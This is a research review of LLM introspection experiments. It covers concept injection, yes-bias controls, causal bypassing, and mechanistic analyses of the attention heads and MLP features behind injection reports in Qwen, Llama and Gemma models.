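Subtracting false positives does not protect against a bias that the injection itself causes. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found such a bias in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. They injected concepts into a sentence, asked whether the model had detected a thought there, and compared the logits for "YES" and "NO" before the model answered. Their measure was the shift that injection causes:

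Δ = [logit(YES) − logit(NO)] with injection − [logit(YES) − logit(NO)] without injection

They then made the same injections while asking questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. A model that detects injections should shift towards "YES" on the detection question and stay put on the factual one. So the evidence for detection is

net signal = Δ for the detection question − Δ for the factual question

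Before adding a control, the researchers counted any shift towards "YES" as a detection, which gave an accuracy of 97.3% for the strongest injection at the lowest layer. But the model started out at −3.96, so even after a shift of 3.19 it still favoured "NO". The shift in the control was 3.22, which left a net signal of −0.03. Over 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and the net signal averaged −0.01. Injection made the model more inclined to say yes to any question, not just the one about detection.

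Lindsey's control questions seem to rule out a bias toward "yes" in Opus 4.1, but the forum post *Introspection or entropy* points out that Lindsey counted how often the model answered yes, and a large shift in logits can leave that count unchanged. Suppose injection adds 5 to the gap between "yes" and "no". On a question that starts at −10, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.005% to 0.7%, so the model still almost always answers no. On a question that starts at −2, it rises from 12% to 95%. If the control questions had more obvious answers than the detection question, the same bias could have changed only the answers to the detection question. Opus 4.1's logits would show whether this happened, but Lindsey reports only answers.

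The post applies the logit test to 14 open-weight models. The average net signal was 0.013, which is indistinguishable from zero, but single models ranged from −2.83 for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to +4.14 for one with 1.7 billion. It would be surprising if the smaller Qwen were so much better at introspection, and the post offers a simpler explanation: injection pulls the gap between "yes" and "no" towards zero whatever the question. If it halved every gap, a detection question starting at −4 would shift by 2 and a factual question starting at −8 would shift by 4, giving a net signal of 2 − 4 = −2. Swapping the starting points would give +2. Neither result would reflect introspection, so the subtraction is fair only when the two questions start from similar gaps.

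Shrinking the gap can't fully explain the reports, however, because it can raise "yes" only to even odds. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* divides 500 concepts by how often Gemma 3 27B detects them, and for the easier half the model reported a detection on about 66% of trials. The study also tested pairs of these easier concepts by injecting the difference between their vectors in each direction. In 23.3% of pairs, the model detected the injection in both directions. If detection depended only on a push along a single "yes" direction, reversing the vector would have pushed the model towards "no".

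Lederman and Mahowald used control questions that resemble the detection question more closely. While injecting concepts into Qwen3-235B, they asked it whether *another* model had received an injection. At many layers it answered yes as often as it did about itself, so those layers provide no evidence of self-monitoring. At other layers it answered yes more often about itself, but it also answered yes to unrelated control questions. At one of the better settings, it claimed on 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and on 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates stayed below the detection rate at the layers where the model distinguished itself from others, and Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some real detection remains. The bias toward answering yes varies greatly with the layer and the model, which is a reason to distrust any detection rate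 reported without a control at the same setting.

### Asking where instead of whether

A bias towards answering "yes" can't raise a model's score when the answer has to be a number. In *sentence localization*, Hahami and colleagues show the model ten sentences, inject a concept into the tokens of one of them, and ask which sentence has the injected thought. They keep the sentences the same and move the injection through all ten positions, so a preference for a certain sentence or position averages out to the chance rate of 10%. In *strength comparison*, where chance is 50%, they inject the same concept into two sentences at different strengths, ask which injection is stronger, and then swap the strengths.

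Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) explain in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* that a bias towards "yes" cannot affect relative judgments, such as which sentence contains an injection or which injection is stronger, because it favours no position over another. Llama 3.1 8B, which had shown no net signal on the yes-or-no question, located the sentence with up to 88% accuracy and chose the stronger injection with up to 83%. The model therefore had information about the injection available for computing an answer, but the yes-or-no question had not elicited it.

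These tasks remove one problem, but their scores are easy to overrate. The prompt tells the model that an injection took place, so the scores don't measure whether it would have noticed without being told. High scores also came only from injections into the first few layers, where the residual stream is still close to the embeddings of the input words. Injecting "dust" into a sentence at these layers may be much like adding an out-of-place word to its text, and a model can find the sentence with such a word in a list without monitoring itself.

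### Causal bypassing

The usual experiment changes a model's internal state and checks whether its report changes too. However, the intervention can cause a true report by a route that doesn't pass through that state. Morris and Plunkett named this problem *causal bypassing* in a 2025 forum post, *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*.

For example, researchers might train a model to make risky choices and then ask about its attitude to risk. If it describes itself as a risk-taker, that description may be based on the tendency it learned in training. But the same training may also have taught it, separately, to describe itself that way. Plunkett's own work faces this difficulty. As Singh and colleagues describe it, he and others trained GPT-4o to make choices for 100 fictional people, using random weights for features such as the size of a flat. The model's statements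 about these weights correlated at 0.54 with the weights behind its choices. Because the weights were random, the model couldn't have inferred them from common sense, and the guesses of a model without this training correlated at only 0.10. Still, training may have stored a separate fact about the weights alongside the weights themselves.

In the injection experiment, naming the concept is highly vulnerable to bypassing, since a "bread" vector directly raises the probability of the word "bread". Morris and Plunkett considered detecting the injection much less vulnerable. A vector for capital letters has no obvious connection to the idea of an injection, so it is hard to see how it could make the model report one except through the altered state.

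A commenter on Morris and Plunkett's post described how an injected concept might make a model answer yes without the model detecting the injection. A playwright who has bet $1,000 on working the word "aardvark" into a play might write a scene about brain stimulation in which a surgeon asks the patient whether they feel anything, and the patient says yes, they see an aardvark. The playwright sees no aardvark and wrote the "yes" only to set up the word. Similarly, a model injected with the concept of bread might answer yes because that is the easiest way to start talking about bread. Morris and Plunkett accepted that this weakened their case.

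Lindsey then changed the prompt so that a model that detected nothing could talk about any concept. Opus 4.1 no longer had to claim a detection in order to mention the injected concept, and it still passed 18% of 50 trials. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* includes this variant and another that penalises any mention of a concept. The models it tested kept reporting injections at moderate rates, without false positives.

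*Introspection or entropy* asks a model whether it detects a thought about one concept while injecting either that concept or a very different one. If models say "yes" because agreeing lets them talk about the injected concept (the aardvark explanation), then injecting "oceans" should make a model less likely to agree that it detects a thought about masquerades than injecting "masquerades" would. None of the 14 models distinguished significantly between matching and mismatched injections. This is evidence against the aardvark explanation, at least in open-weight models, but it also suggests that the "yes" had little to do with which concept was injected.

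### Labels that the text gives away

Injection is artificial, so some researchers have tried to test reports about states that arise normally. In 2025 Ji-An and colleagues gave models short sentences describing actions, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or hate her. They measured where a model's activations for each sentence fell along a chosen direction and used this to sort the sentences into two groups. The model then saw a list of sentences with their group labels and had to predict the label for a new one. It did better than chance, which the researchers took as evidence that models can monitor their own activations.

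Lindsey had remarked that the model might be picking up on the meaning of the examples. One of the directions came from a linear probe for whether an action was wrong, so a model could predict the label just by judging the action. Singh and colleagues tested this by shuffling the right-and-wrong labels before training the probe, which produced an arbitrary direction. The model's activations still had definite values along this direction, but it no longer matched anything in the text. Accuracy dropped almost to what a model would get by always giving the more common label.

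Other directions came from principal component analysis, which finds the directions where activations vary most. To predict these, Singh and colleagues trained classifiers only on the sentences' starting vectors, before the first layer had processed them. The classifiers matched or beat the model's own predictions. Singh and colleagues found a similar result with a 2026 test in which models predict how strongly they hold a remembered fact against a contradicting text. Llama 3 70B had been right about its remembered belief 46% of the time, and a classifier given only the names involved reached 50%.

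If an input-only classifier does as well as the model, there is no longer a reason to think the model avoided the classifier's shortcut, though this doesn't prove the model took it. By Song and colleagues' standard, the model then fails the test. The shuffled labels are weaker evidence, because a model might have access to some of its states but not to an arbitrary direction through them, as people can report their mood but not their blood pressure. Hahami and colleagues note that in Ji-An's results, success depended on how interpretable the direction was and how much of the variation it explained. This pattern would be expected if introspection covered only a few kinds of state, but also if the models were reading the text.

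### Odd prompts and altered activations

Injection avoids this problem, but Singh and colleagues argue that it has another. In Lindsey's design, the statements "someone altered my activations" and "something about my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a correct answer can't show which of them the model detected.

Their prompt-only trials separate the two. The "gaslight" prompt in these trials consists of more than a dozen lines telling the model that it is obsessed with, say, apples and must bring them into everything. Asked only whether it had received an injection, Gemma 3 27B said yes on none of the control trials, 11% of the injection trials and 49% of the gaslight trials. That comparison is a little harsh, since the model had no way to answer that somebody had *told* it to think about apples. Singh and colleagues therefore ran a version with three options. These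 are the answers of Llama 3.1 70B to one wording of it:

| What the researchers did | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injection" | Answered "prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Used the gaslight prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

When there was an injection, the model named the prompt as the cause about as often as the injection, which Singh and colleagues count as a failure. With another wording, it performed near chance and answered "injection" more often. They conclude that the reports reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity.

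The table doesn't fit that conclusion perfectly. Llama answered "injection" more than twice as often after an injection as after the gaslight prompt, so its answers distinguished the two to some extent. It also called more than half of the gaslight trials normal, which would be unexpected from a general detector of irregularities. The rates varied widely between concepts, so this is only weak evidence against the conclusion.

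The layer they injected at also matters. For each model, they searched for the layer and strength at which it detected injections best, and for Llama 3.1 70B this was layer 2 of 80. Lindsey's best layer was about two thirds of the way through the network. A change at layer 2 passes through nearly all the layers, much as a change in the prompt would, so the two may be unusually hard to tell apart. The experiment shows that success on the yes-or-no question isn't evidence of detecting injections specifically, but it is less clear whether a model would confuse the prompt with an injection two thirds of the way through.

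### Detection without identification

If a model detected the injected thought itself, its wrong guesses should be near misses, such as "river" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald checked this with 821 concepts in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Both models reported injections at every layer tested and raised no false alarms in 30 and 50 control trials. Qwen detected 4% to 54% of injections, depending on the layer, but never named more than 14% correctly.

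Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 (74.8%) were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The word makes up about 0.003% of ordinary English text, but Qwen seems to treat it as a standard example of a word. When asked to name a word, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97%. Llama doesn't do this, so its "apple" guesses are harder to explain. Even excluding "apple", the wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts the models were supposed to identify. Lederman and Mahowald infer that the models guess a default word when they can't identify the concept.

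They also found that they could change naming without changing detection much. In one experiment they replaced the model's opening "Ok" with the concept word itself, so that it appeared to have said "Bread" for no reason. When there was no injection, the model never falsely reported one. When there was, the largest gains for Qwen were from 6.1 to 23.8% in correct naming and from 22.7 to 34.1% in detection.

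In another experiment they stopped injecting before Qwen began its answer. Detection barely changed, but for injections in the upper half of the network the model mentioned the right concept much less often. Much of the apparent identification had come from the vector making its own word more likely to appear in the answer. But for injections at layers 20 to 40, mentions didn't fall significantly, so some information about the concept had survived in the cached keys and values. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found traces there that distinguish the injected concept from others on a list. Lederman and Mahowald answer that a trace can persist and influence the output without the model recognising it as a thought. This is fair, but it makes their claim harder to refute, since the same answer could be used to dismiss almost any case where the model names the concept correctly.

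### Whether an alarm is enough

Lederman and Mahowald don't take their results as evidence against introspection, because the model's report that something is unusual depends on an event inside the model that no text reveals. They compare this to an influential account of human introspection by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, which they interpret to mean that people genuinely detect something unusual in their thinking and then make up an explanation for it. People who misidentify the cause of their unease are still right that they feel uneasy. Lindsey's definition also allows for this, since the model may recognise only one property of the thought, such as its being out of place.

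The same reply applies to part of Singh and colleagues' argument. A gaslight prompt, like an injection, changes a model's activations, so a model that reports something unusual after both may be right about its state each time and wrong only about the cause. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor might not know where its states come from. Their deeper objection is that a mere threshold rule could report just as accurately, and even a perfect score on their three-way test wouldn't rule one out.

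The reply seems right for the functional sense of introspection, in which a report only has to be caused by the state it describes. It doesn't establish Lindsey's fourth criterion, which no behavioural score can establish. It also makes the ability less valuable, because a signal that doesn't identify its cause is of limited use to anyone who hopes to learn a model's goals or reasons by asking.

Most of these objections rest on open-weight models, while the result that started the debate came from Claude. In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller reran the main experiments on a wide range of models and called the evidence "fairly messy". Other factors could account for much of what looks like introspection in open-weight models, and Shiller argues that researchers with special access now have to show that their models are different. For Opus 4.1, Anthropic would have to run the logit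 comparison and the three-way test itself, because nobody outside the company can inject anything into the model.

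## Attention heads that report a change and where it was made

Zou and colleagues patched attention heads in three open-weight models, Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. In each model they found 32 heads that affect whether the model reports an injection, and one or two more that affect which position it names. These heads are serious candidates for a dedicated circuit if they do little else.

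### Ten words and at most one injection

Zou and colleagues give the model a list of ten ordinary words, labelled TOKEN 0 to TOKEN 9. They tell it that they may have added a concept vector at one of the words, and ask for the label of the affected word or "none". They compare the logits of the eleven allowed answers at the first output position and take the answer with the highest logit as the model's. The model therefore has no written answer to reread, and no second model is needed to grade one.

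Other versions of the task use letters or number words as labels, and each set of labels is also tested in shuffled order, so the third word might be labelled TOKEN 7. A model that had only learned to link the third place with the label "2" would fail on the shuffled lists.

The concept vectors follow the method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, but that study used 50 randomly selected words. Zou and colleagues tried nearly every eligible English word in each model's vocabulary, kept the 3,000 whose injections the model located best, and narrowed these down to 300, which they split into training, validation and test sets of 100 each. The test concepts therefore played no part in choosing the heads, but the model reports all of them unusually well.

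They also picked the layer and strength that gave each model its highest accuracy. The best layers were near the bottom of the network, at layer 3 in Qwen and layer 0 in Llama and Gemma. The added vectors were three to six times as long as the residual stream they were added to.

Across the six sets of labels, Qwen named the right position on an average of 54% of injection trials, Llama on 44% and Gemma on 66%. Guessing among the ten positions would give 10%. With no injection, Qwen and Gemma correctly answered "none" on almost 90% of trials. Llama did so on only 63%, and with shuffled digits it wrongly named a position on 26 of 30 of these trials.

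Two controls address simpler explanations. In one, the researchers injected random directions of the same length as the concept vectors. Accuracy fell to 0.8% in Qwen, 6.7% in Llama and 0% in Gemma, and the models named a position about as rarely as they did with no injection. In the other, the researchers injected nothing and replaced one of the ten words with the concept word. The models picked out the replaced word on 1 to 11% of trials, depending on the model and labels.

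The word-swap control is weaker than it looks. The question was about changes to the model's hidden state, so a model that detected an odd word should still have answered "none". An ordinary word also doesn't produce a vector several times longer than usual. The model may process an injection this low in the network as a very strange word, as with the sentences that Hahami and colleagues used.

### Gate heads

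In the middle layers of each model, trials that will end in the answer "none" begin to differ at the last token of the prompt from trials that will end in a position. The specific position becomes clear only later, and rather suddenly, at layer 24 in Qwen, 17 in Llama and 29 in Gemma. Zou and colleagues therefore searched the layers just below these for heads that affect whether the model reports anything.

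Patching heads one by one can miss a group that works together, but there are about 10³⁰ ways to choose 32 heads from the 128 candidates in Llama or Gemma, too many to test. The researchers therefore use an optimiser to choose the heads. Each candidate gets a score between 0 and 1. At each training step, the researchers patch the 32 highest-scoring heads, and the optimiser then adjusts the scores to strengthen the effect. Selecting only the top 32 provides no usable gradient, so the optimiser computes the gradient as if each head had been patched in proportion to its score. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.

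They ran this search twice. *Gate-on* starts from a run without an injection and copies in the selected heads' outputs from an injected run, with the aim of making the model name a position. *Gate-off* starts from an injected run and copies in outputs from a clean one, with the aim of making it answer "none". The quantity to raise or lower is roughly

logit of the best position label − logit of "none"

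All patches apply only at the last token of the prompt. These are the results on the test set, averaged over the six sets of labels:

| | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "none", injected run | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| Answers "none", injected run with Gate-off | 81.5% | 60.7% | 80.7% |
| Answers "none", clean run | 89.4% | 62.8% | 87.8% |
| Names a position, clean run | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
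| Names a position, clean run with Gate-on | 41.8% | 69.3% | 62.6% |
| Names a position, injected run | 62.3% | 74.7% | 76.2% |

Gate-off moves the model 85 to 94% of the way from its injected behaviour to its clean behaviour, and gate-on moves it 60 to 86% of the way in the other direction. It makes sense that suppressing a report is easier than producing one, since a report may need several things to go right and blocking any of them is enough to prevent it.

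The researchers chose 32 heads because it was the smallest number they tried at which the chosen heads clearly beat random ones in both directions in all three models. The group is only 3 to 4% of the heads in the whole model, but it is less sparse within the few layers searched, where it makes up a quarter of the heads in Llama and Gemma and a seventh in Qwen.

### Router heads

To find what determines the position, Zou and colleagues patched every head in each model individually, copying its clean output into an injected run and measuring how far accuracy fell. For most heads, accuracy didn't change. The largest drops came from heads 29 and 31 in layer 24 of Qwen, head 24 in layer 17 of Llama, and heads 1 and 11 in layer 29 of Gemma. The position becomes clear at these layers.

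When there is an injection, these router heads shift their attention to the token *after* the injected word, which is usually the "TOKEN" that introduces the next word on the list. Presumably, heads in lower layers have already copied a trace of the injection to that token.

The researchers tested whether this attention decides the answer by redirecting it. For example, they might inject at position 2 but force the router heads to put all their attention on the token after position 7, where they had injected nothing. On average, Qwen then named the position they had pointed the heads to on 63% of trials and the injected position on 2%. For Llama, the figures were 70% and 4%. Gemma was harder to redirect, at 36% and 28%, and with digits in their normal order it still named the injected position more often than the one they had pointed the heads to. Some other part of Gemma must also contribute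 to the choice.

A router head therefore copies the identity of whatever place it attends to, whether or not anything has changed there.

### Combining the two groups

The gate heads are in earlier layers than the router heads and write to the last token's residual stream, from which the router heads compute their queries. Gate-off might therefore work simply by disrupting those queries, so that the router heads have no location to pass on.

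Zou and colleagues checked this by giving the gate heads their clean outputs while supplying the router heads' outputs from an injected run. Qwen still answered "none" on 76% of trials, Llama on 54% and Gemma on 74%, far more often than in an ordinary injected run. Supplying only the router outputs in a clean run hardly changed how often the models named a position. In Gemma the rate fell from 12% to 10%.

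So a location alone doesn't produce a report. This rules out the model translating the injection straight into a label, and the researchers take it as indirect evidence for Lindsey's fourth criterion, metacognitive representation. However, a simple threshold rule like the one Singh and colleagues describe could also block the location or let it through.

The researchers then combined outputs from conflicting injections. Starting from a clean run, they replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from an injection at position i and the router heads' outputs with those from an injection at a different position j. They tested all 90 combinations of positions.

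| Model's answer | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router position, j | 38.0% | 37.8% | 40.1% |
| Gate position, i | 2.9% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| Each of the other eight, on average | 1.1% | 4.1% | 2.0% |
| "None" | 50% | 26% | 39% |

When the models named a position, they usually named the one supplied to the router heads. Llama named the gate position less often than it named a position unrelated to either injection.

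This division of labour is partly a product of the method. During the Gate-on search, the researchers kept the router heads pointed at the right token so that the search would find heads that report a change rather than heads that locate it. The division is also incomplete. Gemma named some position on 43% of trials when the gate outputs came from an injected run and the router outputs from a clean one, and on 62% when both came from an injected run. The effect depends on the labels too. Gemma named j on 63% of trials with ordered digits, the setting used to select the heads, but on only 15% with shuffled number words.

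### Why models report some concepts better than others

Some concepts are much easier for a model to locate than others, even when they are injected at the same layer and relative strength. Zou and colleagues compared 100 well-reported concepts with 100 poorly reported ones, drawn from the bottom of the 3,000 that had passed the first round of screening. Qwen located 48% of the injections in the well-reported group and under 2% in the poorly reported group. The rates were 69% and 21% for Llama, and 84% and 18% for Gemma.

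One possible reason is that the poorly reported concepts cause smaller changes inside the gate heads. Another is that the changes are just as big but point in directions the heads don't read. We can use the attention equations to distinguish these possibilities.

Let q be a gate head's query at the last token, a list of m numbers, and k the key at some earlier token. Their attention score is k · q / √m, and an injection can alter both. If Δ marks a change and a prime marks the value in the injected run, then

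Δscore = (Δk · q′ + k · Δq) / √m

The term Δk · q′ is the dot product of the change in the key with the new query, and k · Δq is the dot product of the old key with the change in the query. Multiplying out the two terms shows that their sum is exactly k′ · q′ − k · q.

If a is the attention weight on a token and v is what the head would copy from it, the head's output changes by

Δoutput = Σ a′Δv + Σ Δa v

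Here Σ a′Δv comes from new content at the tokens the head attends to, and Σ Δa v comes from shifting attention over the old content. When the researchers subtracted the new-content term from the gate heads' outputs, accuracy on the well-reported concepts fell from 48% to 4% in Qwen, from 84% to 14% in Gemma and from 69% to 54% in Llama. Subtracting the attention-shift term lowered accuracy less, to 39%, 74% and 68%. So the gate heads detect an injection mostly through changed content at the tokens they attend to, and less through shifts in attention. For the attention scores, the change in the key also mattered more than the change in the query.

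A small example shows why direction matters. Suppose the query is (2, 1, 2). Injecting "bread" changes a key by (2, 2, 1), and injecting "lamp" changes it by (2, −2, 1). Both changes have length 3, but their dot products with the query are

- bread: 4 + 2 + 2 = 8
- lamp: 4 − 2 + 2 = 4

Dividing by √3 gives score changes of 4.6 and 2.3. These multiply the token's attention weight by about 100 and 10, before softmax rescales the weights to add up to 1. Making the "lamp" change 22% longer would raise its dot product only from 4 to 4.9.

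Real heads have many more dimensions, and the injection changes keys and values at many tokens at once. The researchers used singular value decomposition to split these changes into components, each with its own size and direction. They then compared the size of the main components with how strongly the query or the attention weights picked them up. The table gives the average for well-reported concepts divided by the average for poorly reported ones. For values, it gives the range of this ratio over the five largest components.

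| Well-reported ÷ poorly reported | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the main key change | 1.22 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| How strongly the query reads it | 1.80 | 1.20 | 1.55 |
| Score change at the right token | 5.31 | 1.76 | 2.34 |
| Size of the value changes | 1.12–1.22 | 1.04–1.08 | 1.09–1.18 |
| Alignment of attention with them | 1.49–3.85 | 1.13–1.48 | 1.37–2.90 |

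The changes align better with the queries for well-reported concepts than for poorly reported ones, though the changes are almost the same size in both groups and the lengths of the queries hardly differ. In Qwen, the average score change at the right token was 1.70 for well-reported concepts and 0.32 for the others, enough to multiply the attention there by about 5.5 and 1.4, respectively. That gap is larger than size and alignment alone would produce, because poorly reported concepts also spread their effect over the wrong tokens or change the score in the wrong direction.

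These ratios are evidence against a detector that responds only to the size of a disturbance. They are weaker evidence that alignment causes better reports, because the search picked heads whose outputs carried the signal for well-reported concepts, and we would expect such heads to show some extra alignment with such concepts. Zou and colleagues leave direct manipulation of the alignment to future work.

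### Are these heads dedicated to self-report?

There is good evidence that the mechanism is real. A similar arrangement appears in three model families from three companies. The researchers selected all the heads using ordered digits, and the same heads also worked with letters, number words and shuffled lists, though less well in some settings. Patching the heads changes the answer in the predicted direction each time.

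Zou and colleagues also argue that the failure of random directions is evidence against a general anomaly detector. It does show that the models respond to some directions and not others, but the result may not hold more widely. When Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, asked OLMo 3 32B which of nine sentences contained an injection, the model was right on 89.6% of trials, although half the injections were random directions. Even if it made no errors on the concept vectors, it must have been right on at least 79% of the random directions. Their prompt did not allow the answer "none", so random directions may fail to trigger a report while still leaving a usable trace of their location. A linear probe could recover such a trace above chance even from an untrained network with random weights.

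The router heads, at least, are not dedicated to self-report. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026), which shares three researchers with Zou and colleagues' paper, tested models on ordinary factual questions with four options, adding a passage that argued for a wrong one. The researchers looked for heads that restored the right answer when patched with their output from a run without the passage. The most important were heads 29 and 31 in layer 24 of Qwen3-4B, head 11 in layer 29 of Gemma 3 12B, and head 24 in layer 17 of Llama 3 8B, the release before Llama 3.1.

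These are all the router heads except head 1 in layer 29 of Gemma, which also made the top ten. They work the same way in both tasks. In the persuasion study, they attend mainly to the line break after an option and copy out which option it belongs to, just as they attend to the token after an injected word. Restoring head 24 alone in Llama raised the probability of the right answer by 47 percentage points on average.

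Persuasion isn't essential either. Sun and colleagues took questions that the context left open and added information that settled them. Copying a single head's output from the informative version into the ambiguous one produced the supported answer on 45% of questions in Llama and 47% in Gemma. In Qwen, copying the output rarely changed the final answer, but the same two heads ranked first and third out of 1,152.

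Zou and colleagues' task is a multiple-choice question with eleven options, and the models seem to answer it with the heads they use for any such question. Anything specific to self-report must therefore happen earlier, where something causes these router heads to attend to the token after the injection. In the persuasion study, heads in lower layers write a single feature onto the options, and the router heads attend to the option where it is strongest. An injection might strengthen the same feature, but neither study tests this.

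The search shows only that the gate heads control this one answer, though they could still be more specialised. In Gemma, they overlap with the heads that matter for multiple choice. Eight of the heads in the layers that Zou and colleagues searched are among Sun and colleagues' ten most influential in at least one of their two tasks, and six of these eight are in the Gate-on group. A random group of 32 heads would contain two of the eight on average. In Llama, none of the six corresponding heads is in the Gate-on group.

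The searches for Gate-on and Gate-off also found different groups of 32 heads, so "the gate heads" are not one fixed set. The groups share 16 to 18 heads, well above the five to eight expected by chance. The difference doesn't rule out a gate, since the heads that are enough to start a report need not be the ones whose loss stops it. Llama is the weakest case in another respect, because it reports an injection on most clean trials with shuffled digits, which leaves little for a gate to do.

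Zou and colleagues did not patch the gate heads while a model judged its confidence or answered an unrelated question with a "none" option, so the study provides no direct evidence on whether the heads support other kinds of self-monitoring or whether they are specific to self-monitoring.

### Other searches for self-report in attention

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, found no small group of heads that detection depended on. They trained Gemma 2 9B to detect injected vectors, then removed the five most important heads in one layer at a time. Detection changed by less than 3%. It disappeared only when they held attention at its clean values in all 13 layers above the injection. They concluded that the mechanism is spread through the network.

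Their result conflicts less with the evidence for gate heads than it seems to. The gate heads are spread over several layers, so removing five heads from one layer would leave most of such a group in place. Zou and colleagues' single-head patching also identified only the router heads. Training a model to detect injections may also produce a different mechanism from the one an ordinary assistant has.

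Studies of other self-reports have not yet traced them to individual heads. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-32B to predict, without reasoning first, which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning. Attention at layer 60 was spread over more tokens than in a run where the model answered the dilemma directly. Copying that attention pattern into the direct run accounted for 23.9% of the difference between the two answers' logits. However, the two runs had different instructions, so attention would be expected to differ somewhat even without introspection.

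Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced how Gemma 3 27B states its confidence in an answer to a trivia question. Information about confidence collects at the line break right after the answer, where interventions work best around layers 21 to 25. It then reaches the token from which the model gives its rating, around layers 30 to 35. Replacing the activation at the line break with one from a low-confidence trial lowered the model's stated confidence, although the question and answer stayed the same.

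The route for confidence ratings resembles the one for injections. In both, the token after an item holds information that the last token later retrieves. Multiple-choice answers also depend on this route, so it may be common in transformers generally rather than a sign of shared machinery for self-report. Kumaran and colleagues intervened on whole positions and layers, so their results don't show whether any of the heads that retrieve a confidence rating also retrieve the location of an injection.

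## Feed-forward features that switch off a default "no"

Attention heads can carry the trace of an injection to the token where the model answers, but the model must still convert that trace into a "yes" or a "no" there. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* examines this step in Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer model, and attributes most of it to the MLPs.

### Which injections Gemma notices

The researchers injected 500 concepts at layer 37, with 100 trials for each. Gemma reported an injection on 38.2% of trials, but the rate varied widely by concept. It detected 55 concepts at least 90% of the time and 63 never. It detected garlic on every trial, once answering with "an incredibly pungent and slightly pungent little fellow", but never detected silk, mirrors or irony. Gemma tended to do best with vivid, concrete things, whereas Opus 4.1 had done best with abstract nouns.

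Gemma raised no false alarms on trials without an injection when the prompt numbered the trial from 1 to 10, as the study's prompts did. But some other numbers cause false reports, and the words "Trial 30" reliably lead Gemma to report detecting a thought about apples. Ordinary text can therefore also trigger whatever produces these reports.

### Features that promote "no"

For each layer above the injection, the researchers replaced the MLP's output in injected runs with its average output in clean runs. Replacing layer 45's output had the largest effect, reducing detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. They also copied outputs from injected runs into clean ones, and only the layer 45 MLP raised detection significantly. They call MLPs at about this depth "causally necessary and sufficient" for detection. That is too strong, because Gemma still made over 60% of its usual detections after they replaced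 layer 45's output.

The study used *transcoders* to look inside the MLPs. A transcoder is a separate network that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input. It has far more units, called features, than the MLP, but only a few are active at once, and people can often describe what each one responds to. The transcoders have about 262,000 features per layer, or 6.3 million across the 24 layers above the injection.

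The researchers scored each feature at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer:

push towards "yes" = activation × d · (u_yes − u_no)

Here d is the direction the feature writes to the residual stream, and u_yes and u_no are the directions that raise the logits for "yes" and "no". The 200 features with the most negative scores became candidates for *gate features*, which promote a default "no". The top candidate is in layer 45 and activates just before an emphatic "no", as in "a strict no-no".

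An active gate feature makes a report less likely. The gate heads that Zou and colleagues found have the opposite effect, since copying their outputs from an injected run makes a report more likely.

Without an injection, the gate features are highly active and Gemma leans towards "no". Adding or subtracting a concept vector lowers their activation. A typical gate's activation forms an inverted V when plotted against injection strength (negative for subtraction), with its peak at zero.

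### Why an inverted V takes two stages

A simple feature takes the dot product of the stream h with its own pattern w, adds a constant b, and sets anything below zero to zero. When a researcher injects a concept vector v at strength α, the value before this cut-off is

w · (h + αv) + b = (w · h + b) + α(w · v)

This value is a straight line in α, so if it falls as we add "bread", it must rise as we subtract "bread". The cut-off can flatten one end of the line, but it can't put a peak in the middle. A gate whose response is an inverted V therefore needs an input that has already gone through a non-linear step.

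The researchers propose that this input comes from *evidence carriers*, which are features in earlier layers, mostly just above the injection. Each becomes more active as the stream moves further in the direction it responds to, and its output to the stream suppresses the gates.

In this invented example, each of four carriers responds to a push in one direction: towards "bread", away from "bread", towards "lamp" or away from "lamp". A carrier's activation equals the size of the push in its direction, or zero if there is none. The gate starts at 10 and falls by 2 for every unit of carrier activation. The model answers "no" if the gate is above 4.

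| Injection | Towards bread | Away from bread | Towards lamp | Away from lamp | Gate | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | no |
| Bread +2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | no |
| Bread +4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| Bread −4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| Bread +2, lamp −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| Silk +4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | no |

As the strength of "bread" goes from −4 to 4 in steps of 2, the gate's value is 2, 6, 10, 6 and 2, which is the inverted V. A push of 2 towards "bread" is too weak to produce a report on its own, but adding an equally weak push away from "lamp" produces one. No carrier responds to "silk", so the model denies that injection however strong it is.

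Gemma has far more carriers than this, and they overlap. Some are specific to a topic, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to an injection of "granite". Others are general, such as features for interjections and informal changes of subject.

To test whether carriers suppress the gates, the researchers reset the carriers to their values from a clean run while leaving the injection in place. Across six example concepts, the top gate's activation rose from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. Resetting only the strongest 5% of carriers also had a large effect, while resetting features with weak connections to the gate changed little.

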